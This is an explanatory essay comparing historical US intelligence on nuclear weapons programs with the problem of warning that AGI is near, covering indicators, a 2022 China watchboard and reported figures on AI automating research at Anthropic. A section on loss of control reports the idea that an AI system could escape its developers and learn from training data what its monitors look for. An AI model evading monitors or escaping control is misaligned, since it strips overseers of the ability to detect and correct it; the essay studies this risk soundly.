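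In March 1998, a government led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office in India. The BJP's election manifesto had committed it to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", but Indian leaders told American officials that they were reviewing national security policy and were unlikely to do anything hasty. On 13 April, the CIA circulated a paper on the new government that barely mentioned nuclear weapons and suggested that no change was imminent. India carried out nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May. The CIA paper is included in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006), a collection of documents that the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson gathered for his book *Spying on the Bomb*.

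George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah told reporters that American failings and Indian secrecy were about equally to blame. Only a few senior Indians had known of the plan, and the people preparing the test had avoided the kinds of activity that had given them away in 1995. On the American side, analysts and policymakers had assumed that the BJP would behave like a Western party, which might drop a campaign promise once in office. They also could not see why India would give up economic benefits in order to test.

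The agencies had also assigned few people to the problem. One analyst regularly watched for Indian tests, and satellites were taking more pictures than anyone had time to examine. After the tests, Jeremiah had ten analysts study the evidence for five days, and they could piece together signs that something might have been going on, but they already knew India had tested. Similar activity had come and gone at Pokhran throughout the 1990s, so an analyst in early May would have had to notice what was different this time.

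Richelson finds the official explanations for failing to predict India's nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998 "strikingly similar", which suggests that the agencies had not fixed the problems they identified the first time. The agencies did foresee Pakistan's tests later in May 1998. Jeremiah doubted that a warning would have stopped India from testing in 1998, although he thought one probably had in 1995.

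### Iraq

American analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the Gulf War of 1991 and later overestimated it. Before the war, they knew that Iraq wanted a bomb but missed much of what it was doing to get one. After the war, international inspectors found a large program to enrich uranium. Part of it used calutrons, which analysts had not expected anyone to use again. The Manhattan Project had relied on these machines, which use huge magnets, but the United States had long since abandoned them as inefficient.

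In October 2002 US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgement. Most believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. Part of their evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's main centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed that Iraq had restarted its program. After the American invasion in 2003, investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to revive it.

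*Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German intelligence, briefly discusses Iraq and gives two reasons for the error. Iraq was deliberately vague about its weapons to deter Iran, and US intelligence failed to accept that inspections had worked. The discoveries of 1991 probably mattered too, since Iraq had already fooled inspectors once and analysts could easily believe it was doing so again. But Iraq's evasiveness was weak evidence of a secret program, because Iraq would also have been evasive if it only wanted Iran to think it had one.

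### Counting the errors

Five famous cases can't show how often the agencies were wrong, because people remember failures better than routine successes. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, tried to count both. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of the research, found both overestimates and underestimates. He and Adam Mount published a later version in 2014 as *Misestimation*.

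Montgomery reviewed US intelligence on 16 states suspected of seeking a bomb, from wartime Germany to Iraq in the 1990s. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, the review had found by 2010 that US intelligence overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. This suggests a tendency to overestimate, but it is not enough to assume that any particular estimate is too high.

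Montgomery blamed policy for many of the errors. In the 1990s, when Washington was talking to North Korea, analysts thought the country was on track to make a few plutonium bombs. By 2002 relations had worsened, and analysts were also warning of a secret uranium program. Montgomery thought the warnings followed the policy and doubted the uranium program. But the timing alone can't prove this, because new evidence could have caused both the warnings and the tougher policy. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American experts a modern centrifuge plant, which did not confirm every detail of the earlier warnings but made them much more credible. Whether a researcher judges an old estimate to be an error can therefore depend on when the study is done.

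*Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which covers India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s, finds by contrast that agencies did not habitually exaggerate, except where they expected an arms race. It also finds that more information about a government's intentions did not in itself make estimates more accurate.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers did not all count the same thing. An agency can overestimate a country's desire for a bomb while underestimating its ability to build one. The results also depend on whether researchers count countries or individual estimates. If they count Iraq once, they have to choose between the two opposite errors about it or average them, but counting each estimate separately would record both.

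### Bottlenecks, concealment, foreign help and assumptions

Analysts often estimated a country's progress toward a bomb from whatever seemed hardest for it to get. This method gives a reliable earliest date only if analysts know every way around the obstacle. The Soviets got around theirs by using poor ore, the Chinese by using uranium instead of plutonium, and the Iraqis by using obsolete machines. Missing such a route can only make a forecast too late, which helps explain why analysts underestimated all three programs. Counting equipment makes a forecast too early when a country has the equipment but lacks the will or skill to finish a bomb.

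Concealment also led analysts to both underestimate and overestimate nuclear programs. British intelligence told ministers in 1969 that it could give six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground test. It acknowledged that India could hide preparations for a test meant only as a demonstration, which is roughly what happened in 1974. Iraq later misled analysts by hiding things even though it had no program. Acting on intelligence can also make the next warning harder to get, as may have happened after the United States protested to India in 1995.

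Foreign help is harder to assess. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, published American accounts of the project, and German specialists such as Nikolaus Riehl, whose team produced uranium near Moscow. It also knew that a bomb would work. Yet as late as 1950, CIA analysts did not believe that Soviet espionage had helped. Steury thinks they should have respected the Germans' expertise more, because Heisenberg had been "on the verge of building a bomb". The Alsos mission had found no evidence of that, but Steury's argument is stronger for Riehl, whose skill was in making uranium metal.

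Montgomery, by contrast, thinks outsiders overrate foreign help. He argues that every later nuclear program took longer than the Manhattan Project because ideas and equipment are hard to transfer (Wilson Center, *Alexander H. Montgomery*). Libya and Iraq both received plenty of help and still failed. The two views can both be right, since the Soviet Union had the scientists and factories to use what it received, while Libya lacked them.

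Analysts filled the gaps in their evidence with assumptions drawn from their own country. They used the American timetable to estimate when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and American politics to interpret an Indian manifesto. Best thinks the tendency to dismiss foreign actions that look irrational is harder to correct than any organisational fault. Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts and people who would argue for a different conclusion from the same evidence. He acknowledged that some CIA analysts would say they had already done this and still reached the same answer as in previous years.

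## How does warning of AI progress differ from warning of a weapons program?

The nuclear record is a guide to AI warning only where the two problems are alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same differences recur across these works: AI is software, it changes fast, private companies lead it, and outsiders find it hard to monitor. Hatz thinks the comparison is still worth making, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear method would fail for AI. But most of these works are about treaties and regulation, and a difference that would make a treaty unworkable may matter less to an intelligence agency, which doesn't need the other side's consent.

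| Feature | Nuclear weapons program | AGI | Effect on warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips and electric power | Easier to see, harder to interpret |
| Range of uses | Few | Almost any | Harder |
| Who does the work | Governments, in secret | Mostly companies, many of which publish | Easier, but with more exaggeration |
| Spread | Slow, because it takes factories | Fast, because a model is a file | Harder |
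| Speed of change | Years | Months | Harder |
| Threshold | A test explosion | Perhaps none | Harder to confirm |
| Intention | Often hidden | Often declared | Easier to learn, but less informative |
| Source of danger | A government's decision | A government's decision or the system itself | Harder, and possibly at home |

### Chips and uranium

A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, so analysts who know how much of these materials a country has can estimate the largest arsenal it could build. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has no equivalent. Advanced chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and relies on machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. But Horowitz and Kahn expect China to catch up eventually, and they point to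 reports of large-scale chip smuggling. Developers can also get more from their existing chips by improving their methods.

A country's chip supply puts a much looser limit on what it can build than its uranium supply does. Physicists know roughly how much fissile material a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs, and better methods reduce the amount needed for any given result. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, cites the shock over DeepSeek's cheap models as evidence that a rival's progress is hard to gauge. Those who were shocked because they expected a chip shortage to hold China back made much the same mistake as the analysts who expected a uranium shortage to delay the Soviet bomb.

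Some researchers think that AI is easier to monitor because it needs so much computing power. Hatz describes a 2023 study by Baker, who examined how inspectors verified nuclear arms agreements. He concluded that verifying agreements on AI might be no harder, provided that governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Political scientist Sarah Kreps writes that AI lacks countable signs such as missiles, but that governments could track a developer's use of computing power and energy (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House).

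The large data centres that train AI today are easier to find than the early Soviet bomb program was. In 1946 American analysts couldn't photograph Soviet sites from orbit or study a commercial market in reactor parts. But much of that advantage comes from better sensors, which would also help detect a bomb program today. China in 1964 is a fairer comparison. American analysts had photographs of the uranium plant at Lanzhou and still misjudged what it was producing. It is even harder to judge what a data centre is doing, because the same building can train a new model or run an old one. Large-scale computing should make it easier to discover that a big AI project exists, but it helps much less in judging how close the project is to AGI.

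### A technology with many uses

In 1946, the very pure calcium leaving Bitterfeld was good evidence of a Soviet bomb program because nobody had another use for so much of it. A new data centre is weak evidence of an AGI project because almost everybody has a use for AI chips, and a government that only wanted AI in its hospitals and factories would also build large data centres. Nuclear analysts had less innocent activity to sort through. Even now, Horowitz and Kahn note, nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy.

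Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps, say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors could visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but to check what an AI system was for, they might have to see its algorithms, training data and how the armed forces used it, which few governments would allow. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI itself will fail.

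Only part of this argument carries over to intelligence. Spies don't need a government's permission, so its refusal to admit inspectors doesn't rule out warning. An agency watching for AGI also has less need to distinguish civilian from military work, because it would want to detect a civilian company's AGI too. The distinction matters more after a system is detected, when leaders want to know whether a rival's military can use it. Vaynman and Volpe think that armed forces could convert some commercial AI to military use in hours, whereas older technologies took months. If so, learning that a new system is commercial would give leaders little assurance that a rival's military couldn't soon use it.

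### Companies that publish

The American and Soviet governments isolated the scientists who built their bombs, and no one in Washington in 1948 could get hold of a Soviet reactor to test. Many AI developers, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. An American analyst can therefore run a Chinese model and test it.

The largest advantage AI analysts have over their nuclear predecessors is that companies publicize their progress. Vaynman and Volpe assume this will last, since companies profit from announcing their achievements, but they add that a visible commercial industry could conceal military work. A company's unreleased systems may also be better than the models it has published. Kreps points out that the important progress lies in data, private code and private computing clusters.

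Commercial openness also distorts the evidence. The Soviet government wanted the Americans to think that its bomb was far off, whereas a company raising money wants investors to think that AGI is close. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the same collection, notes that companies have strong incentives to promote AGI's potential and are much more vocal about it than the US government. An analyst who took their announcements at face value would tend to warn too early.

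Analysts also have more actors to follow. Kreps observes that commercial developers may pursue different timetables from their governments. A source in the Chinese leadership could report Beijing's plans accurately and still know little about what an individual company was doing.

### Copying and theft

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds important differences between governing physical and nonphysical assets. This difference also matters for warning. Soviet spies obtained American bomb secrets during World War II, but the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, and it tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. A thief who copied the weights of a finished AI model would have the product itself and need only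 a few chips to run it.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and another contributor to the collection, writes that the leading companies are far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their models. Mueller suggests that China might even prefer to let the Americans get to AGI first, then steal the results and concentrate on using them.

China would therefore get AGI when its own laboratories build it or when it obtains someone else's, whichever comes first. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is four years from AGI and an American company with poor security is two years away. An agency that studied only Chinese research would tell the president that he had four years, when he might have little more than two. To do better, it would have to know how close American companies were to AGI and how well they protected their work. If a company published its model's weights, nobody would have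 to steal them, and groups with no AI program to watch would have the model as well.

According to Hatz, Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that the key ideas behind advanced AI would leak even under security as strict as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, and that rival teams would stay close behind. If he is right, an American breakthrough is an indication that other countries will soon make the same one.

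### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos describe defence planning as depending on two clocks, the pace of weapons development and the pace of science, and argue that AI will put them out of step. Their example is predicting the shapes of proteins, which matters for defence against biological weapons. In a regular scientific competition, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose steadily from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. Extending that trend would have put near-experimental accuracy in the 2070s, but the AI system AlphaFold reached it within a few years.

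Even without a jump, fast progress makes an old estimate misleading. Suppose that an agency measures a laboratory's best system, and that measured capability then doubles every four months. After *t* months, the true figure is this many times the estimate:

2^(*t*/4)

If the quantity being estimated doubles every four months, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 2.8 (2^1.5) after six months and 8 after a year. A year-old measurement of a fast-moving AI laboratory could therefore be badly wrong even if every assumption behind it was sound. A nuclear estimate goes out of date more slowly. A reactor that has run at steady power for two years has made only a third more plutonium than it had made six months earlier.

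The arithmetic assumes a measure that can sensibly double, such as the length of task that a system can complete. A system that managed ten-hour tasks would manage tasks of about 28 hours six months later, but a system that scores 60 per cent on a test has no room to double its score. The calculation also assumes that the laboratory in question keeps pace with the leading companies, which it may not. If its doubling time is six months, the factor after half a year is 2, and if it is three months, the factor is 4. A system that scores 2.8 times as high may also be much more or much less than 2.8 times as useful.

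An old estimate is less of a problem when forecasting dates, provided that the trend holds. Suppose the danger point is eight times the measured level. That is three doublings, which take a year at one doubling every four months. A reader who opens the report six months late can subtract six months from the forecast. But the report can't show whether the pace has changed since it was written, so the agency needs fresh measurements mainly to check the trend.

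Analysts disagree about how much a few months matter. Generous and colleagues think a lead of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage. They also note that the United States responds slowly to new threats. Work on the first Columbia-class missile submarine, for example, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. But a rival would face delays too. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who also wrote for the RAND and Perry World House collection, argues that an AI system's ideas would need engineering, production and training before a military could use them. Mueller expects armed forces and economies to need more than a few years to absorb AGI. A warning that came when AGI arrived might therefore still be early enough to help against new missiles or submarines, but it would probably be too late for cyber attacks, which need little manufacturing.

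### Is there a moment when AGI arrives?

Jacob Stokes of CNAS divides the US–China competition over AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, and both have it. He cautions that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence turns out to be "neither discrete nor observable". These are separate conditions. A secret laboratory could make a discrete breakthrough without any outsider noticing, while the spread of electricity through cities was easy to observe but gradual.

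There are good reasons to doubt that AGI will arrive in a discrete step. Horowitz and Kahn point out that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even a crude one transforms its position, whereas AI becomes more valuable as it improves, with no obvious step. They allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might create such a step, but regard the idea as unproven. Differing definitions of AGI also make its arrival harder to identify. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Brundage predicts AI that can do almost all valuable computer work by the end of 2027, while Kreps, who has a different kind of system in mind, puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away.

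An agency that warned about a particular ability instead of AGI would still have to decide what level of that ability called for a warning. Analysts may choose different levels, but the disagreement matters less when progress is fast. Two analysts whose thresholds differ by a factor of 16 will give dates 16 months apart if capability doubles every four months, and eight years apart if it doubles every two years.

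The claim that nobody would observe AGI's arrival is harder to judge. The Modern War Institute article argues that there will probably be no equivalent of the filter papers that revealed the Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and that neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to know for certain when the other has reached AGI. People might also be slow to recognize AGI, especially if it doesn't resemble a human mind. Vaynman and Volpe instead assume that other companies and governments will see breakthroughs fairly clearly, and Kreps assumes enough openness for them to follow test results and the scale of training. Neither paper tries to prove its assumption. Mueller, whose paper appears alongside theirs, expects outsiders to find the rate of progress hard to monitor precisely.

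A company that wanted customers would announce that it had built AGI, perhaps prematurely. A military laboratory would keep it secret, and so might a company that feared theft or regulation, or preferred to use the system for its own research. Stokes's warning is therefore most plausible for the secret projects that an intelligence agency would most want to find.

A nuclear test came too late to serve as a warning, but it settled arguments about whether a country had the bomb. Even in 1949, some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviets had one until corroborating evidence persuaded them. If AGI has no such moment, analysts can still warn that it is getting closer, but they may never find out whether they were right, and a skeptical president could remain unconvinced.

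Kreps thinks this uncertain period is more dangerous than AGI itself, because governments may misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She concludes that faster and more visible progress would be safer. Brundage disagrees because he thinks speed leads companies to cut corners on safety. On either view, leaders would need regular estimates throughout the period, with less emphasis on a single announcement at the end.

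### Intention and loss of control

AI companies are much more open about their aims than India's government was in 1998. Mitre told the Senate that leading laboratories in the United States, China and elsewhere were in "hot pursuit" of AGI. A laboratory will say that it wants to build AGI whether or not it is close to doing so. Analysts can therefore learn almost nothing about how close it is from its stated aims, and have to rely on evidence of capability.

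Governments' intentions are less clear. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley's. A decision by Beijing to commit money and chips to AGI would still be worth discovering.

If the danger is that people lose control of an AI system, there is no intention in the usual sense for intelligence agencies to detect. Before a country tests a bomb, its leaders decide to do so, officials pass on orders, and engineers prepare a site. Agencies can look for evidence at each step. An AI system would escape its developers' control without any such decision, and the developers might be as surprised as anyone. The Modern War Institute article describes nuclear security as a matter of controlling people, and AI safety as also requiring control of a system that might outwit its makers.

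Developers could lose control of an AI in the United States as easily as in China, and perhaps sooner, since American companies lead in the most advanced models. The best evidence would then be in a company's own test results and records of how its systems behave, which its staff would see long before any spy. A warning would also call for a different response. Generous and colleagues point out that deterrence works on an adversary that can recognise a threat and weigh the consequences of ignoring it, and they doubt that an uncontrolled AI would respond that way. They want the government to study such systems on computers cut off from all networks, and to have teams and resources ready.

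They also raise a problem of secrecy, which they liken to handing an adversary one's war plans. Developers train AI on public text, including discussions of how to detect a system that misbehaves. A future AI system might learn from this training data what its monitors were looking for, just as India may have learned from an American protest what satellites could see.

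## Which indicators would show that AGI is getting closer?

Any list of indicators that AGI is getting closer is partly a guess about how the technology will develop, because nobody knows exactly what a laboratory has to do to build it. Nuclear analysts could list the signs of a bomb program because they knew roughly what a country had to do to build a bomb. Most proposed indicators of AGI concern a laboratory's inputs, its outputs, its leaders' conduct, or the share of its research that AI does.

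| Group | Indicator | What it might show | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Large purchases of chips or electric power | The laboratory is preparing a bigger training run | It has more customers to serve |
| Inputs | A jump in spending or hiring | Its owners expect a breakthrough | Investors are keen on AI in general |
| Outputs | A jump in test results | Its systems are more capable | The developers trained the system on similar questions |
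| Outputs | Its systems take over a new kind of work | The ability holds up outside tests | The company cut its prices |
| Conduct | Leading researchers stop publishing | They have found something sensitive | The company is protecting trade secrets |
| Conduct | Researchers need permission to travel | The government values what they know | It fears that foreign firms will recruit them |
| Conduct | New guards and isolated networks | The laboratory has a model worth stealing | Hackers recently broke in |
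| AI's share of research | AI does more of the laboratory's own research | Progress may soon speed up | AI does routine tasks while people still set the pace |

### Inputs, outputs and conduct

Inputs to AI development give the earliest warning, but they have little diagnostic value while everyone is buying more of them. *AI in 2030*, by the AI-trends research organisation Epoch AI, forecasts that computing power, investment, data and energy use will keep growing exponentially until 2030.

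A break in the trend would be more informative, though it could have several causes, and Epoch lists changes in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and substantial automation of AI research. Only the automation of research would be a sign of AGI. An analyst might look for a laboratory using far more computing power than its customers could account for.

Outputs are closer to what leaders want to know, since most definitions of AGI are about ability, but a jump in ability is hard to explain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past scores on four measures of ability, then checked which curve best predicted scores it had held back. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, caused by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The gain was real, but progress might slow again once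 developers had got the most out of this new kind of model.

Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting would probably have found the same result more worrying, because they thought many other abilities depend on reasoning, including long-range planning and work on unfamiliar problems.

Insiders usually know the most, and their conduct can reveal what they believe. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. Silence from an AI company is weaker evidence, because companies have many other reasons to stop publishing, while university physicists had little other reason to stop all at once.

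### How much three indicators add up to

Suppose analysts want to know whether a Chinese laboratory is within a year of a system that can do AI research without human help. They put the chance at 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19. Then they learn three things:

- The laboratory's leading researchers have stopped publishing, which analysts judge to be 3 times as likely if it is close as if it isn't.
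- Its researchers now need permission to travel, which is 2 times as likely.
- It has leased another large data centre, which is 1.2 times as likely.

Statisticians call these multipliers likelihood ratios. If the indicators are independent, analysts can multiply them together:

3 × 2 × 1.2 = 7.2

The odds rise from 1:19 to 7.2:19, which is a probability of 7.2 / (7.2 + 19), or about 27 per cent. "Independent" here means that seeing one indicator would not make analysts expect another if they already knew whether the laboratory was close.

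The two signs may well not be independent, because a single secrecy order from Beijing could both stop researchers from publishing and restrict their travel. If the two always occur together, the travel limits add no evidence once analysts have noticed that publication has stopped. If they only often occur together, the travel limits add a little, perhaps a likelihood ratio of 1.3 instead of 2. If analysts discover that Beijing gave the same order to every AI laboratory in the country, neither sign is evidence about this one in particular.

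| What analysts assume | Combined ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three indicators are independent | 7.2 | 27% |
| Silence and travel limits partly share a cause | 4.7 | 20% |
| Silence and travel limits always occur together | 3.6 | 16% |
| Every laboratory received the same order | 1.2 | 6% |

The absence of an indicator is evidence too. Suppose 60 per cent of laboratories that were close to AGI would stop publishing, against 20 per cent of the others, which gives the ratio of 3 used above. If the researchers are still publishing, the ratio is 40 to 80, or 0.5, and the original estimate of 5 per cent falls to about 2.6 per cent. But a ratio of 3 could also come from 6 per cent and 2 per cent. In that case, continued publication would barely change the estimate, because most laboratories would keep publishing even if they were close. Analysts should therefore record both percentages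 as well as the ratio.

The weakness of this method is that the ratios are judgements, because nobody has built AGI and there is no record from which to calculate them. An analyst who gave silence a ratio of 1.5 would get 16 per cent from three independent indicators instead of 27. The arithmetic can't settle that disagreement, but colleagues can use it to see exactly what they disagree about.

### The 2022 watchboard

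The one public attempt at an indications-and-warning system for general AI is the prototype "watchboard" for China that Hannas and colleagues described in July 2022. They used published sources, mostly in Chinese, to find out who was taking what steps toward general AI. They did not yet try to measure how far anyone had got. They followed three lines of research:

- Mainstream machine learning uses large amounts of data and computing power to train software.
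- Brain-inspired AI imitates the brain, and some of its researchers map the connections between brain cells in detail.
- Brain-computer interfaces link people's brains to machines, which might let the two solve problems together.

They described ten organisations for each, including the search company Baidu, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a brain-interface laboratory at Tsinghua University. They included one institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences twice because of its importance.

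The team started with these organisations to build a relational database, which stores people, institutions and the links between them in connected tables. They added Chinese presenters at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors from Chinese academic journals. An analyst could then map who worked together and who cited whom. Much of the work was cleaning the data, for instance recognising the same institute under different names. Hannas and colleagues call it a "fantasy" that data science alone could do the job.

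To turn the database into a watchboard, they drew up three lists. The first has 31 general signs, such as larger budgets, concentrations of computing power, hacks of technology companies, secret AI programs and the "disappearance" of significant researchers. The second has 20 research topics, from language understanding to brain implants. The third has keywords in English and Chinese. Software would periodically search for these in the database, in academic papers, and in news and other material online, and alert a human analyst to any match. They planned to keep the keyword list to 100 to 200 terms, including scientists' names, and to survey experts on how much weight each term deserved.

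Without those weights, the general signs are hard to use. The list treats improving budgets and hardware, which were found almost everywhere in AI, the same as the disappearance of a leading researcher, which would be unusual. Hannas and colleagues acknowledged that they had no precedents to work from. In their terms, a watchboard follows progress toward a defined end, while monitoring is "observation without expectation", and their project was somewhere between the two.

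The team reports one early success and one failure. The success was at Xiamen University, which a 2017 survey of AGI projects had dropped after the university's best-known program ended. In 2021 the team searched its database and the internet and found a revived AI institute there, with many new permanent posts and professors who wrote about AGI. Xiamen researchers had co-authored 93 papers with the technology company Tencent and 46 with Huawei. But the team found no "hot" AGI program. Many universities work with Tencent on ordinary computer vision, so the papers are weak evidence of AGI research, and nobody has confirmed what Xiamen was doing.

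In May 2021 a large AI computing centre opened in Wuhan, and Huawei and the Academy of Sciences' automation institute announced a "general artificial intelligence" platform in the city. The team missed both at the time, but in hindsight they thought there had been signs. A Wuhan university department ranked second in China for AI papers in 2020. When the team compiled research grants for 2018 and 2019, they had also set aside as an outlier a grant of about $10 million to a Wuhan brain-imaging scientist, when the average was under $120,000.

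These signs probably would not have helped, and a better watchboard might have drawn attention to Wuhan for the wrong reason. The same department had already ranked first in 2015, so its position was not new. The grant was for mapping brains, while the automation institute's main project was a large model inspired by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI.

Hannas and colleagues recommended expanding the pilot to a team of about a dozen, more than half of them Chinese linguists or analysts, working outside classified systems if possible. They also thought China was very good at adopting other countries' inventions, and wanted the United States to monitor how well it did so.

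Four months after Hannas and colleagues published, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and large language models have driven most of the progress in AI since then. The researchers had already discussed these models. They described Baidu's language model with 260 billion parameters and quoted a document from the online retailer Alibaba that called very large models a breakthrough on the way to general AI. They also wrote that data-heavy methods received most of the money and attention in China and elsewhere.

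Two-thirds of the places on the list of organisations went to research on brains and brain-like chips. The Beijing Academy appears under brain-inspired research even though it had built a model comparable to GPT-3. The keyword list includes "cyborg", "brain transplant" and "mind uploading" but not large language models. Some keywords would also have found the wrong articles. The Chinese term for "architecture search", a way of designing neural networks, uses the word for the architecture of buildings. "Relative strength index" is a stock-market measure with the same initials as recursive self-improvement, the process of AI improving itself.

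They may have chosen this emphasis partly because they believed what Chinese scientists told them. In a survey they ran in 2020, 74 per cent of the Chinese AI researchers who responded said that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI. It was sensible to follow several approaches when nobody knew which would work, and brain research may still matter. The larger problem was that the alerts depended on a fixed set of keywords, which would be least reliable when the field changed direction. A team could have fixed this with little effort by updating the keywords every few months.

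### AI's share of AI research

Recursive self-improvement is on the 2022 keyword list, but neither list of indicators includes AI doing AI research. Many people now want that indicator more than any other, because faster AI research could speed up progress in every other ability. A speaker at the Federation's meeting defined AGI as a system able to "automate the process of automation". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that finding out how much AI is speeding up AI development takes direct evidence from inside companies, because public tests can't reveal it.

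In September 2026 Anthropic published some indicators, including its R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Epoch AI has also divided an AI company's research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI can automate each.

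IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic measured AI's share of its internal work. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including staff messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did.

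Anthropic was therefore using its own model to judge that model's contribution, and outsiders cannot repeat the exercise without the records. The cutoff between levels may also exaggerate the change. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to that level at once.

The share of research work that AI does is not a direct measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose AI learns to do instantly the tasks that take up 26 per cent of a laboratory's research time, and everything else takes as long as before. The work now takes 74 per cent of the time, so research goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect at Anthropic could be larger, because Claude helps with most of the other work, or smaller if people have to spend time checking what it does. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the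 next version* says it was unclear from the figures how close the company thought it was to recursive self-improvement.

METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic's AI was improving, spending about 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

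This is much better evidence than the index, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team disagreed on some points. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. An outside analyst would have seen a company keeping secrets both for business reasons and because it was making progress.

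Much of the acceleration also occurred in models Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi believes the acceleration is real, but acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump and otherwise no change in pace.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity are a poor indicator of AI progress. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet the company's progress had only doubled. They may have been much faster at tasks that weren't holding research up, or they may have overestimated their productivity. METR (2026) had already warned in May, in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing reply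 as a negative one.

Sceptics have questioned whether any of this amounts to self-improvement. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* did not separate the contribution of AI from those of computing power, data and human researchers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a "bait and switch", because it showed people writing code faster rather than a system improving itself. METR later answered the point about training compute, but it did not refute Marcus, since it found that people were still in control and mostly used AI as an assistant. Even so, a government worried about the pace of progress would want to know that the pace had doubled, even if people were still in control.

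Even with a written threshold, it was unclear whether Anthropic had crossed it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company's safety policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's twice-as-fast threshold.

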